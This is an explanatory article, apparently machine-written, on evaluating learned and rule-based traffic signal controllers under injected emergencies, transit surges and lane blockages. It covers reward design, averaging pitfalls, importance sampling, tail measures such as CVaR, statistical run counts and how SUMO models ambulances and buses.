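# Testing learned traffic signal controllers with injected emergencies, transit surges and lane blockages

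## How learned signal controllers work and why they are tested with rare events

A traffic signal controller is the device or program that sets which streams of traffic at an intersection get a green light and for how long. Millions of intersections still use preset timing plans or simple rules tied to a detector in the road. Over the past decade or so, researchers have also built learned controllers, whose control policies a computer finds by optimisation on simulated or recorded traffic. The policy can be a neural network or a few lines of code. Researchers mostly compare these controllers in ordinary traffic and by average delay, the mean waiting time over all vehicles in a run. These runs rarely include ambulances, waves of buses or broken-down trucks. Newer tests add them as injected events, whose time, place and rate the tester chooses.

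### One intersection, one decision

Where two streets cross, vehicles from each of the four approaches can go straight, turn left or turn right, and each of these is a movement. A phase is a set of compatible movements that get green at the same time. For example, northbound and southbound traffic can go straight together, but northbound traffic can't do so with eastbound traffic because their paths cross. A common layout has four phases: straight ahead on the north–south street, left turns from that street, and the same two for the east–west street.

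Every change of phase loses some seconds, because the signal has to show yellow and red before the next green can start. In *sumoITScontrol*, a collection of standard controllers for use in simulation, Riehl, Kouvelas and Makridis (2026) explain that frequent switching helps serve long queues but increases this lost time. Each phase also has a minimum and a maximum green time. Some controllers keep the phases in a fixed order and vary only how long each phase lasts, while others can switch to any phase.

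The controller gets its information from detectors, which may be wire loops in the road surface, cameras or radar. In *The Real Deal*, a review of the obstacles to using learned controllers on real streets, Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022) note that loops are accurate in all weather but wear out, and that cameras do worse at night. The controller receives a short list of numbers, such as how many vehicles are waiting in each lane, how many are approaching, and which phase is green.

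RESCO, a benchmark that Ault and Sharon introduced in *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* in 2021, has the controller read its inputs and pick a phase for each intersection every 10 seconds, or 360 times an hour. If that phase is already green, it stays green for another 10 seconds. If not, the signal shows yellow for 3 seconds and then gives the new phase 7 seconds of green.

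### The controllers that serve as yardsticks

Fixed-time control does not use detector data. *SignalClaw* (Lei, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that gives the main straight-ahead phases 25 seconds of green and the turning phases 5, with 3 seconds of yellow between phases. Actuated control extends the current green by a set amount when a vehicle passes over a detector. The RESCO version of greedy control gives green to the phase with the most vehicles waiting and approaching.

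MaxPressure goes one step further and also counts the queues on the streets that the vehicles would drive into. For each movement it subtracts the downstream queue from the upstream queue, adds up the differences within a phase, and gives green to the phase with the largest total. Suppose the counts are as follows, with no other vehicles approaching:

| Phase | Waiting upstream | Queued downstream | Pressure |
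|---|---|---|---|
| North–south, straight | 7 + 5 = 12 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 2 |
| East–west, straight | 4 + 3 = 7 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 6 |

Greedy control picks north–south, where 12 vehicles wait. MaxPressure picks east–west, because the north–south vehicles would mostly join the back of another queue. (The full method also needs to know what share of vehicles turns which way at the next intersection, in order to estimate the downstream part.)

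The MaxPressure rule comes from radio networks, where it schedules data packets, and two groups independently adapted it to traffic signals in 2012 and 2013. It is appealing because it provably keeps queues from growing without limit whenever any admissible way of running the signals can. *PointQ model of an arterial network* (2015) reports a simulation of a main road with extra traffic diverted from a freeway, in which MaxPressure with ten decisions per cycle cut the average total queue from 200 vehicles under fixed-time control to 75.

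The proof rests on assumptions that rare events tend to break. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists them: queues take up no space, so a full street never blocks the one behind it; every turning movement has its own queue; and turning shares stay fixed. When a truck blocks a lane, queues spill back and drivers turn off to avoid it. The proof also covers only the total length of the queues and does not limit how long any one vehicle waits.

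### Controllers that learn

Most learned controllers use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. The state is the list of numbers from the detectors, the action is the choice of phase, and the reward is a score the program receives after each action. The reward is often the negative of the number of queueing vehicles, so shorter queues score higher. Chen and colleagues cite a systematic count of the literature in which 30% of the work based the reward on queue lengths, 13% on vehicle delays and 9% on waiting times.

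A controller that chased the best immediate reward would do badly, since clearing one queue now can create a worse one a minute later. Many methods therefore estimate a longer-term value, written Q, for every action *a* in every state *s*:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next state, the maximum is taken over the actions *a′* available in that state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts future rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9. Keeping the current green leaves 10 vehicles queueing, and the best value afterwards is −30, which gives −10 + 0.9 × (−30) = −37. Switching uses some yellow time and leaves 14 vehicles queueing, but the best value afterwards is −20, which gives −14 + 0.9 × (−20) = −32. Switching is the better choice, even though its reward over the first ten seconds is lower.

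A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that estimates these values. Its estimates are poor at first. The training program runs the simulation repeatedly, sometimes picks a phase at random to see the effect, and after each step moves the network's estimate slightly towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. Lei and colleagues trained theirs for 200 simulated episodes, with a choice of phase every 5 seconds. Their network has more than 16,000 parameters, and an engineer cannot tell from them why it holds a red light.

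That opacity is the main reason for developing a second family of learned controllers, which are written as code. A search procedure tests many short formulas for scoring a phase and keeps those that do well in simulation. Earlier systems assembled the formulas from a fixed set of arithmetic operations, whereas in SignalClaw a language model (GPT-5.4) writes them. The search starts from a rule that only counts waiting vehicles. The best rule found on one of the test networks switches to a different formula when more than five vehicles wait in a lane. The language model is used only during the search, and the finished controller is a few lines of Python.

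*Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from a trained neural controller. A language model proposes scoring formulas, a checking step sends faulty ones back for repair, and the search keeps formulas that agree with the neural controller's choices and do well in traffic.

In ordinary conditions, readable code can control signals about as well as a DQN. In Lei and colleagues' six routine scenarios, average delay was 44 to 52 seconds with fixed-time control, 12 to 15 with MaxPressure, and 7 to 10 with both the DQN and the evolved code. These results come from one simulated grid of 16 intersections, so the ranking may not hold for other street layouts.

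### Why an ambulance counts as one vehicle

The queue reward counts an ambulance the same as any other vehicle. Suppose nine cars wait on the main street, which has green, and an ambulance waits on the side street. Another ten seconds of green would let five of the nine cars through, while switching would spend three seconds on yellow and release only the ambulance. Ignoring new arrivals, the reward is −5 for staying and −9 for switching, just as it would be if the ambulance were a delivery van. A reward based on waiting time does penalize each extra second the ambulance waits, but no more than it would for any other vehicle.

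The state has the same gap. If the input is a count of vehicles per lane, a van and an ambulance produce identical inputs, so a fixed policy must treat them identically. Changing the reward alone therefore achieves little. A DQN with a heavy penalty for ambulance delay but no input about ambulances could learn at most to favour the approaches where they tend to appear. Adding the input without changing the reward also fails, because the DQN is not rewarded for using it. Lei and colleagues add a third cause, the absence of emergency vehicles from their DQN's training traffic. MaxPressure and greedy control are not trained, but they also count vehicles without distinguishing between types.

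Little of the older research dealt with this. Chen and colleagues cite a systematic count in which only three of 160 papers on reinforcement learning for traffic signals modelled anything other than private vehicles.

Weighting each vehicle by the number of people in it helps buses. Lei and colleagues assume 30 people in a bus and 1.5 in a car, so one bus weighs as much as 20 cars. *OCC-MP* (2024) adds occupancy to the MaxPressure calculation, with a similar effect. Occupancy weighting does almost nothing for an ambulance carrying a crew of two and a patient, so ambulances need a separate rule or weight to get priority.

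### Three families of event, and two ways of giving way

The events that testers inject fall into three families, and they differ in how much of them shows up in ordinary detector counts.

An emergency vehicle barely changes the traffic counts. A surge of cars or buses changes them a lot, so a controller that has never had any information about events can still respond to it, but it is unclear whether its choices remain sensible at counts far above those in its training. When the surge is made up of buses, the counts also understate the number of people. When a broken-down car or a crash blocks a lane, a queue grows behind it. A rule that favors long queues treats this one as demand, even though green time given to that lane moves hardly anyone.

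Traffic engineers have long had two methods for special vehicles. Preemption interrupts the normal signal sequence to give an emergency vehicle a green. Transit signal priority adjusts green times in favour of buses or trams but keeps the sequence. For example, if a bus will reach the stop line four seconds after its green should end, the signal holds the green a little longer. The controller may refuse a request for priority, but not one for preemption. Preemption is also more disruptive, and Chen and colleagues note that signals typically need several cycles to recover from it. A controller that gives an ambulance an instant green therefore delays other traffic, including vehicles that arrive after the ambulance has gone.

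Both methods assume the controller has information about the vehicle. Event-blind controllers, such as the DQN and MaxPressure versions described above, have no inputs that indicate an event is happening. Event-aware controllers receive such inputs, which in SignalClaw include the distance to the nearest emergency vehicle, the phase it needs, the number of buses upstream and the number of blocked lanes. SignalClaw chooses which of several specialised rules to run using a fixed order of precedence: emergency, blockage, transit, then congestion.

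If an event-aware controller beats an event-blind one on ambulance delay, the advantage may come more from its inputs than from its learning method. Lei and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their own comparison as one between whole systems. Their simulator also reports each ambulance within 200 metres without error or lag. They estimate that satellite-based detection of real emergency vehicles lags by 5 to 15 seconds. An ambulance travelling at 50 km/h covers 70 to 210 metres in that time.

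### Why these tests run in a simulator

A microscopic simulator lets researchers stage a crash on a chosen street at a chosen minute and repeat it for each controller, which they cannot do on real roads. It moves each vehicle separately, using rules for following the car in front and changing lanes. Macroscopic simulators treat traffic as a flow, which is faster, but they cannot show the delay to a particular ambulance because they do not track individual vehicles. SUMO, an open-source microscopic simulator, is the most widely used in research on learned signals. Its interface lets an outside program read the state of the traffic at each step, set the signals, and add or stop vehicles.

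The simulator SUMO sets departure times, routes and driving behaviour partly at random, and Riehl and colleagues warn that a small improvement in a single run may lie within that random variation. Testers can address this by running every controller with the same set of several seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices. Repeated runs matter more for rarer events, because a run with three ambulances yields only three ambulance waiting times.

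There is also little alternative to testing in simulation yet. In 2022, Chen and colleagues knew of no reinforcement learning controller in use on real streets. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) still described the method as largely undeployed and noted that most simulated studies assume stable traffic.

### An early warning from ordinary traffic

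Even without rare events, a different street layout changed the rankings. Before RESCO, developers of learned controllers mostly tested them on scenarios they had built themselves. Ault and Sharon rebuilt several of the leading methods and first checked them on artificial grids like those in the original papers. The methods performed about as well there as their developers had reported. For example, MPLight, a DQN that uses pressure as its state and reward, beat MaxPressure by 11%, compared with the reported 13%. Ault and Sharon then tested the methods on SUMO models of Cologne and Ingolstadt, with real street layouts and calibrated traffic. The table gives the delay per vehicle in seconds, including time lost to slow driving as well as standing.

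| Network | IDQN | IPPO | MPLight | FMA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingolstadt, one intersection | 21.5 | 19.9 | 28.3 | 25.4 |
| Ingolstadt, corridor | 31.2 | 30.7 | 48.2 | 49.0 |
| Ingolstadt, region | 59.6 | 67.7 | 78.2 | 90.4 |
| Cologne, one intersection | 26.1 | 55.1 | 28.7 | 30.1 |
| Cologne, corridor | 24.0 | 22.1 | 83.7 | 25.4 |
| Cologne, region | 22.1 | 21.5 | 60.4 | 33.3 |

IDQN is the simplest of the four designs. It runs a separate DQN at each intersection, with no coordination between them. It beat MPLight and FMA2C, the two methods with built-in coordination, on all six networks. Ault and Sharon suspect that MPLight does worse because all its intersections share one set of parameters, which works on a regular grid but fails where every intersection has a different shape. They did not tune the methods separately for each network, so some of the gap may come from settings rather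 than design.

The figures are also from each method's best training episode, averaged over five seeds, which makes unstable methods look better than they are. IPPO, which uses nearly the same network with a different learning algorithm, has the lowest delay in four of the six rows. Over the last ten episodes of training, IDQN does better everywhere except the Cologne region.

Five years later, Xie and colleagues found the same difficulty when they took neural controllers trained on Manhattan traffic and ran them in a Los Angeles network. MPLight matched or improved on its reference travel time in 28% of cases, FRAP in 24%, and EcoLight in 8%. Two other methods could not run there because the Los Angeles intersections have different signal phases.

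## What an average score hides and how event frequency changes it

In the Cologne and Ingolstadt tests, the controllers ranked differently on different streets. The ranking of the same controllers on the same streets can also change if the score includes a different share of ambulances, buses or blocked lanes. How much it changes is mostly arithmetic, which is easier to follow with invented round numbers.

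### How an average dilutes a rare delay

Average delay combines the delay of ordinary vehicles and that of emergency vehicles in proportion to their numbers. If *p* is the share of emergency vehicles, then

average delay = (1 − p) × ordinary delay + p × emergency delay

In a hypothetical hour, 3,000 vehicles cross a network and 12 of them are ambulances, so *p* is 0.004. Ordinary vehicles wait 10 seconds on average. If the ambulances wait 15 seconds, the average delay is 0.996 × 10 + 0.004 × 15 = 10.02 seconds. If they wait 79 seconds, it is 10.28 seconds. The extra 64 seconds per ambulance raises the average by only 0.26 seconds.

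A rival controller could make up that difference by saving each ordinary vehicle a quarter of a second. Random variation is often larger than that. In the routine scenarios of Lei and colleagues, the DQN's average delay had a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.5 seconds across five seeds. Their test with an ambulance every 300 seconds gave results much like those of the invented hour. Ambulances waited 14.7 seconds with the evolved code and 78.5 seconds with the DQN, yet the DQN had a slightly lower average delay, at 11.3 seconds compared with 11.5.

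The change in the average grows in proportion to *p*:

| Ambulances among 3,000 vehicles | Share | Change in average delay if each ambulance waits 64 s longer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.06 s |
| 12 | 0.4% | 0.26 s |
| 30 | 1% | 0.64 s |
| 300 | 10% | 6.4 s |

Only the last row, with an ambulance every 12 seconds, would make the problem obvious from the average alone.

These figures hold ordinary delay constant, but giving way to an ambulance usually delays other drivers. Suppose each early green saves the ambulance 64 seconds and makes 40 other vehicles wait 2 seconds longer. Total delay then rises by 80 − 64 = 16 vehicle-seconds per ambulance. With 12 ambulances among 3,000 vehicles, average delay rises by 12 × 16 / 3,000 = 0.06 seconds. A tester who looked only at the average would prefer the controller that leaves ambulances waiting. Testing with more ambulances would widen the gap,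 since each one adds to the total delay. The simplest remedy is to report emergency delay separately.

### Counting people instead of vehicles

Person-delay is each vehicle's delay multiplied by the number of people in it, summed over all vehicles and divided by the total number of people. Suppose 1,000 cars with 1.5 people each wait 10 seconds, and 20 buses with 30 people each wait 60 seconds. The average delay per vehicle is (1,000 × 10 + 20 × 60) / 1,020, or about 11 seconds. The average per person is (1,500 × 10 + 600 × 60) / 2,100, or about 24 seconds, because the buses carry 29% of the people but are only 2% of the vehicles.

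Suppose a second controller favours the buses, so that buses wait 20 seconds and cars wait 12. Its average delay is higher than the first controller's per vehicle (12.2 seconds) but much lower per person (14.3 seconds), so which controller scores better depends on the measure.

The ranking of the controllers can depend on the assumed bus occupancy. With *n* people per bus, total person-delay is 15,000 + 1,200*n* seconds for the first controller and 18,000 + 400*n* for the second. The totals are equal at 3.75 people per bus, so the second controller has the lower total unless the buses are nearly empty. But if the second controller had cut bus delay only to 55 seconds, its total would be 18,000 + 1,100*n*, and the totals would be equal at 30 people per bus. The first controller would then rank higher if the tester assumed 25 people per bus, but lower if the tester assumed 35.

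Ambulance delays still have little effect on average person-delay. With three people in each of the 12 ambulances and 1.5 in each of the other vehicles, an extra 64 seconds per ambulance raises the average by only about half a second.

### The weight at which two controllers swap places

A scenario suite usually contains several kinds of run, such as ordinary traffic, runs with ambulances and runs with a blocked lane. The suite score is a weighted sum:

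suite score = w₁ × delay in scenario 1 + w₂ × delay in scenario 2 + …

The weights add up to 1, and a lower score is better. Here are two invented controllers and a suite with two scenarios:

| | Ordinary scenario | Event scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 10 s | 60 s |
| Controller B | 12 s | 20 s |

If the event scenario has weight *w*, A scores 10(1 − w) + 60w and B scores 12(1 − w) + 20w. The scores are equal when 2(1 − w) = 40w, which gives *w* = 2/42, or 4.8%. A wins below that weight and B wins above it. More generally, if one controller is better by *g* seconds in ordinary traffic and the other is better by *h* seconds in the event,

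break-even weight = g / (g + h)

A tester can set this weight without meaning to. If a suite has 12 equally weighted scenarios and only one includes an event, that scenario has a weight of 8.3%, and B wins. Adding 18 more ordinary scenarios with the same delays lowers the weight to 3.3%, and A wins. Lei and colleagues use six routine and six event scenarios, so an equal average would put half the weight on events. They report each scenario separately, so readers can choose the weights.

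The search that produces a learned controller also uses weights. Lei and colleagues evolved their ambulance rule with weights of 0.6 on emergency delay, 0.25 on the delay of normal vehicles and 0.15 on queue length. If both delays were in plain seconds, cutting mean emergency delay by one second would count as much as cutting mean ordinary delay by 2.4 seconds. (They rescaled the delays first, so the actual ratio may differ.) In the plain average, with 12 ambulances among 3,000 vehicles, the same cut would count as much as cutting mean ordinary delay by 0.004 seconds. A controller tuned with the search's weights may well look mediocre when scored by the plain average.

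With more than one kind of event, the mix matters as well as the total frequency. Suppose controller A is better by 2 seconds in ordinary traffic and by 6 seconds when a lane is blocked, while controller B is better by 40 seconds for ambulance runs. If ambulance runs get 10% of the weight and ordinary traffic gets the other 90%, B wins by 0.1 × 40 − 0.9 × 2 = 2.2 seconds. With the ambulance weight fixed at 10%, every 10 percentage points moved from ordinary traffic to blockages cuts B's lead by 0.4 seconds, so A overtakes B once blockages have more than 55% of the weight.

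The discussion so far treats the delay within each scenario as fixed. More events per hour can change those delays, because a signal may not have recovered from one preemption when the next ambulance arrives. In Lei and colleagues' tests, ambulances under MaxPressure waited 42 seconds when one arrived every 300 seconds and 72 seconds when one arrived every 120 seconds. Raising the number of events per hour is therefore a different test from giving more weight to the hours that contain an event.

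### Testing rare events often and weighting them back

If a tester runs every event at its real frequency, most of the computing time goes to uneventful hours. If a lane is blocked in 2% of real hours, a hundred simulated hours would contain about two blockages. The tester can instead use importance sampling, staging a blockage in 50 of the hundred hours and correcting for this by weighting each run by its real probability divided by its probability in the test.

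In this example the weight is 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04 for a blocked hour and 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96 for a clear one. If delay is 40 seconds in blocked hours and 10 in clear hours, the plain mean of the hundred runs is 25 seconds. The weighted mean is (50 × 0.04 × 40 + 50 × 1.96 × 10) / 100 = 10.6 seconds, the same as 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 40. The tester gets a realistic average and has 50 blocked hours to study instead of two. That average still hides the long delay in blocked hours, so the 40-second figure should appear beside it.

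In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) applied the method to automated cars. To their knowledge, they were the first to create safety test scenarios for these cars this way. They built a model of cut-ins from the roughly 174,000 lane changes, out of 403,581 recorded in Michigan, in which the gap was closing. They then made tight gaps more common in simulation and weighted the results to correct for the change. To estimate how often another vehicle would cut in dangerously close, they needed 364 simulated lane changes, about one-sixteenth of the roughly 5,900 that plain sampling needed for the same precision. Their headline figure of 2,000 to 20,000 times is much higher because it compares miles driven, and their simulation skips the uneventful miles between lane changes. A signal test cannot skip as much, because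 an ambulance's delay depends on queues that built up before it arrived.

The weights should reflect how often each event occurs in real traffic. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) produced dangerous situations on a simulated highway 2 to 20 times as often as plain sampling did, but they point out that the resulting accident probability is meaningful only if the tester can estimate how ordinary traffic behaves. In the blocked-lane example, a real share of 1% gives an average of 10.3 seconds and a share of 4% gives 11.2. If A and B are less than a second apart, that uncertainty could change which one scores better. Without good records of event rates, it is safer to report the result for a range of rates, together with the break-even weight.

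The correction also requires every real event to have some chance of appearing in the test. If the tester only blocks lanes in the middle of a street, reweighting the runs cannot account for a breakdown at the stop line, because no run includes one. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025), which deals with changes to a model's inputs, uses uniform sampling by default partly for this reason.

A weighted average is also less reliable when a few runs have most of the weight. *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026) checks for this using the largest share of the total weight that any one run has and the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. With blockages in 50 of the hundred hours, the effective sample size is 52, so the overall average is about as reliable as one from 52 equally weighted runs. With blockages in 99 of them, the single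 clear hour would have 98% of the weight and the effective sample size would be 1.04. The tester would have learned a lot about blockages, but the estimate of overall delay would depend almost entirely on that one clear hour.

An algorithm that chooses test cases can miss a whole kind of failure. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a test problem with three separate failure regions, where adaptive sampling easily overlooks the third and then gives a biased failure probability. The sampled runs may still look consistent, so both weight checks could miss the error.

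The failure rate in a targeted search does not estimate the real failure rate. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, added errors to a truck planner's estimate of where the nearest vehicle was. Ordinary random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 simulations. With the same planner, a search by reinforcement learning caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, and a search with a diffusion model in 3.1% of 300. The reinforcement learning search also used much less likely errors and tended to settle on one pattern. Similarly, a suite of hand-picked ambulance scenarios can expose a weakness in a signal controller, but a count of the bad runs doesn't show how often the weakness would matter on the street.

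### Measures of the worst outcomes

Even when emergency delay is reported separately, it is a mean, so many short waits can hide a few very long ones. Three other measures describe the longest delays. The worst case is the longest single delay. A percentile is a cut-off, so 95% of ambulances wait no longer than the 95th-percentile delay. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 5%.

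Suppose two controllers each serve 100 ambulances:

| | Controller C | Controller D |
|---|---|---|
| 90 ambulances | 10 s each | 18 s each |
| 5 ambulances | 40 s each | 50 s each |
| Worst 5 ambulances | 200 s each | four at 60 s, one at 260 s |
| Mean | 21 s | 23.7 s |
| 95th percentile | 40 s | 50 s |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 200 s | 100 s |
| Worst case | 200 s | 260 s |

C is better on every measure except CVaR. The percentile stays the same however long the last five ambulances wait, and *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) objects to it for this reason in settings with rare catastrophes. The worst case depends on one ambulance and tends to get longer as the tester runs more simulations. Zhao and colleagues add that worst-case tests ignore how likely the case is, so they may not compare designs fairly. D is better on CVaR, which uses all five of the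 longest waits. Choosing D seems right if a wait of more than three minutes could be fatal, but a city that cares about typical response times could reasonably choose C.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that CVaR also equals the mean under the least favourable reweighting of the outcomes, where no outcome's probability may rise by more than a set factor. For the worst 5%, that factor is 20. A tester who can't settle on event weights can use CVaR to limit how far the weights may depart from the observed frequencies.

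CVaR over all vehicles can still hide ambulance delays. In the hour with 3,000 vehicles, the worst 5% of waits belong to 150 vehicles. Even if all 12 ambulances are among them, they make up only 8% of that group, so the other vehicles' waits again dilute theirs. To measure ambulance delays, the tester should compute CVaR over ambulances alone. With 60 ambulances, though, the worst 5% is only three vehicles, so the figure will be very uncertain.

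### When a slow controller looks robust

One way to measure how well a controller copes with an event is to divide its delay during the event by its delay in ordinary traffic. Suppose an event raises delay from 50 to 55 seconds under a slow controller and from 10 to 16 seconds under a fast one. Drivers wait 39 seconds less with the fast controller during the event, but the slow one looks more robust because its ratio is 1.1, compared with 1.6 for the fast one.

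The ratio favours the slow controller because its ordinary delay is the denominator. A controller that already wastes much of its green time also has less to lose when a lane closes. Lei and colleagues' figures show the pattern. Fixed-time control had a delay of 47.3 seconds in their first routine scenario and 53.2 with a blocked lane, a rise of 12%. The DQN went from 7.9 to 12.8, a rise of 62%. In seconds, the DQN's rise was slightly smaller, 4.9 against 5.9. (Traffic in the two scenarios may have differed in other ways, so the blockage may not explain the whole rise.)

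The delay during the event is what matters to the people waiting, and the increase in seconds measures how much delay the event added. The ratio of event delay to ordinary delay is more useful for comparing versions of one controller with similar ordinary delay, where a jump in the ratio can point to a fault. Dividing every controller's event delay by that of one common baseline, such as MaxPressure, gives all controllers in a scenario the same denominator. When the tester averages over scenarios, this division also gives less weight to those in which the baseline does very badly.

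### How many runs and how many events

Learned controllers add a source of variation that fixed rules don't have, because training the same method twice can produce two different networks. Changing only the seed for the simulated traffic does not measure how much those networks differ. Lei and colleagues' five seeds, for example, control departure times and routes. Testers who want to compare training methods rather than particular trained networks also need to repeat the training.

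Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, report that 3 to 10 training runs are usual in reinforcement learning. They ran each of five methods 100 times on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from those runs to see how much the scores would vary. For at least one pair of methods, the published order may have been backwards. They also found that choosing the best score during training, instead of the final one, could change a result by more than the real gap between methods. Ault and Sharon report delays from the best training episode, so their results are open to the same doubt.

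A confidence interval shows how precisely a few runs estimate the mean. It is the mean plus or minus a multiplier times the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the multiplier for 95% confidence as 4.30 with three runs and 2.26 with ten, approaching 1.96 as runs accumulate. With five runs it is 2.78. For ambulances under Lei and colleagues' DQN, a mean of 78.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 32.4 give an interval of about 38 to 119 seconds, compared with 11 to 18 seconds for the evolved code. The difference between the two is convincing, but the DQN's mean is a very rough estimate.

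This formula assumes that results follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, but results from learned controllers can be far from that shape. Patterson and colleagues trained a DQN on a small navigation task in which about 5% of runs failed badly. A tester who did ten runs would see no such failure about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). With five runs, the tester would see none 77% of the time, and would then report a good mean with a narrow interval. In this example, they needed about 20 runs to capture the variation and 30 to estimate the mean accurately.

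The interquartile mean, a common way to steady a score, makes the problem worse here because it drops the top and bottom quarters of results and averages the rest. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it for combining many tasks, where a few extreme scores can dominate the mean, but Patterson and colleagues warn that for a single method it can discard the failures. In a test of rare events, the discarded results may include the runs that the tester was looking for. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest plotting the share of runs above each score. This suits ambulances better because it would show the share that waited more than 10 seconds, more than 20, and so on.

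More runs narrow a confidence interval, but they do not make the controller more consistent. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore objects to using such intervals to measure how much performance varies. Patterson and colleagues suggest a tolerance interval instead, which covers a chosen share of individual runs, such as 90%, with a stated level of confidence.

Counting events instead of runs can make a sample look larger than it is. Five simulated hours with 12 ambulances each provide 60 waiting times, but ambulances in the same hour face much the same queues. A standard correction is

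effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where *n* is the total number of events, *m* the number per run and *r* the correlation between two events in one run. If *r* is 0.3, an invented value, the 60 ambulances are worth 60 / 4.3, or about 14 independent ones. Adding a sixth ambulance-filled hour would help more than adding 12 ambulances to the existing five. For the same reason, a tester who estimates uncertainty by resampling the data should resample whole runs.

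The number of independent events also limits what a tester can conclude from a record with no failures. If each event fails with probability *q*, the chance of no failures in *n* events is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a *q* of roughly 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. No failures in 60 independent ambulance trips is compatible with a failure rate of about 5%. With an effective number of 14, the limit is nearer 19%. Warner and colleagues' 2,000 simulations without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 0.15% under the same conditions. A tester would need 3,000 independent trips to lower the limit to one in 1,000. At 12 trips an hour, that would take 250 simulated hours even if trips within an hour were unrelated.

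The limit is deliberately pessimistic, so comparing it with an observed rate can mislead. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises this mixing of methods. Suppose one controller has no failures in 60 trips and another has one in 600. A tester who uses the rule of three for the first and the observed rate for the second would compare 5% with 0.17%, and the first controller would look 30 times worse mainly because it had fewer trips. Giving both controllers the same number of trips, with the same seeds, avoids this.

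## How emergencies, surges and blockages are built into a simulation

Two testers can each send 12 ambulances through a network in an hour and still run very different tests. One might let the ambulances drive through red lights while cars pull aside, and the other might make them wait in line like other traffic. Surges and blockages involve similar choices, so testers need to report these choices along with the delays.

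### Ambulances

The simulator SUMO sets an ambulance's access to the road separately from its right to break traffic rules. According to the *Emergency Vehicle Simulation* page of its documentation, a vehicle in the "emergency" class may use lanes closed to ordinary cars, overtake on the right and pass a long line of cars on the wrong side of the road. A separate blue-light device lets it ignore red lights. Once it has stood still for more than a second, it also takes any lane that gets it further along the road. The tester sets its speed separately, and the documentation's example allows 150% of the speed limit.

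The blue-light device, which lets an ambulance drive through red lights, changes what emergency delay measures. With the device, an early green helps the ambulance mainly by clearing the cars in front, whereas an ambulance that has to stop at red can be delayed by the signal even on an empty street.

Other drivers give way only if the simulation uses SUMO's sublane model, in which a vehicle can take up part of a lane's width. Cars within 25 metres of the ambulance then move to the sides and leave a gap in the middle. By default, a nearby driver has a 57.7% chance of reacting each second and a more distant one 18.9%, so about 92% of nearby drivers and 47% of more distant ones would react within three seconds.

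*Retrieval Augmented Generation-Enhanced Distributed LLM Agents for Generalizable Traffic Signal Control* (2025) takes the opposite approach. A language model picks the phases, and its instructions state that emergency vehicles keep their place in the queue. Under that rule, an ambulance's delay depends heavily on how early the controller detects it. Suppose 12 cars are waiting at a red light and leave at a rate of one every two seconds once it turns green. With 3 seconds of yellow for the other street, clearing them takes 27 seconds. An ambulance travelling at 50 km/h covers the last 200 metres, the detection range that Lei and colleagues use, in 14 seconds. Even a controller that reacts at once would delay it by about 13 seconds. To avoid that delay, the controller would need to detect the ambulance about 375 metres away.

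*Emergency Vehicle Preemption Strategies using Machine Learning to Optimize Traffic Operations* (2026) describes a model that decides when preemption should start at each of several intersections ahead of an emergency vehicle. The model is trained on data from a simulated corridor and uses vehicle detections, the current signals and the emergency vehicle's location. The aim is to clear the queues before the vehicle arrives without holding up cross traffic longer than necessary.

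The ambulances' routes and the intervals between them also affect how difficult the test is. Lei and colleagues send ambulances along random routes through their grid. *Virtual Traffic Police* (Wei, Wang and Yang, 2026) simulates a single intersection for an hour and sends ten ambulances through one approach at regular intervals. Using one approach makes the ten trips easier to compare, but the test leaves out ambulances from other directions and trips through several signals.

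Regular intervals can also line up with the signal's cycle. If a fixed-time signal repeats every 80 seconds and an ambulance reaches it every 120 seconds, the ambulances arrive at only two points in the cycle. At intervals of 300 seconds, they arrive at four. A fixed-time controller could look very good or very bad depending on whether those points fall in the green. Random gaps between ambulances avoid this. With random arrivals averaging one every 300 seconds, about 18% of ambulances would come within a minute of the one before, which tests whether the signal can handle two calls in quick succession.

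Even with these settings chosen carefully, the simulated ambulance may be too fast. *Analysis of the traffic behavior of emergency vehicles* (Bieker-Walz, Behrisch and Junghans, 2018) compared SUMO's vehicles with real-world records and found that the simulated ones generally crossed an intersection faster.

### Bus timetables and surges

Lei and colleagues give buses their own lanes, so a bus waits at red lights but never behind cars. In a shared lane, the signal has to clear the cars ahead of the bus first, as it does for an ambulance. Their results for bus priority may therefore not hold on streets without bus lanes. A bus stop just before the intersection adds another difficulty, because holding a green for a bus that is still picking up passengers does not help anyone on board. A tester can also draw a random passenger count for each bus instead of giving every bus 30 passengers, so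 that the controller has to choose between full and nearly empty buses.

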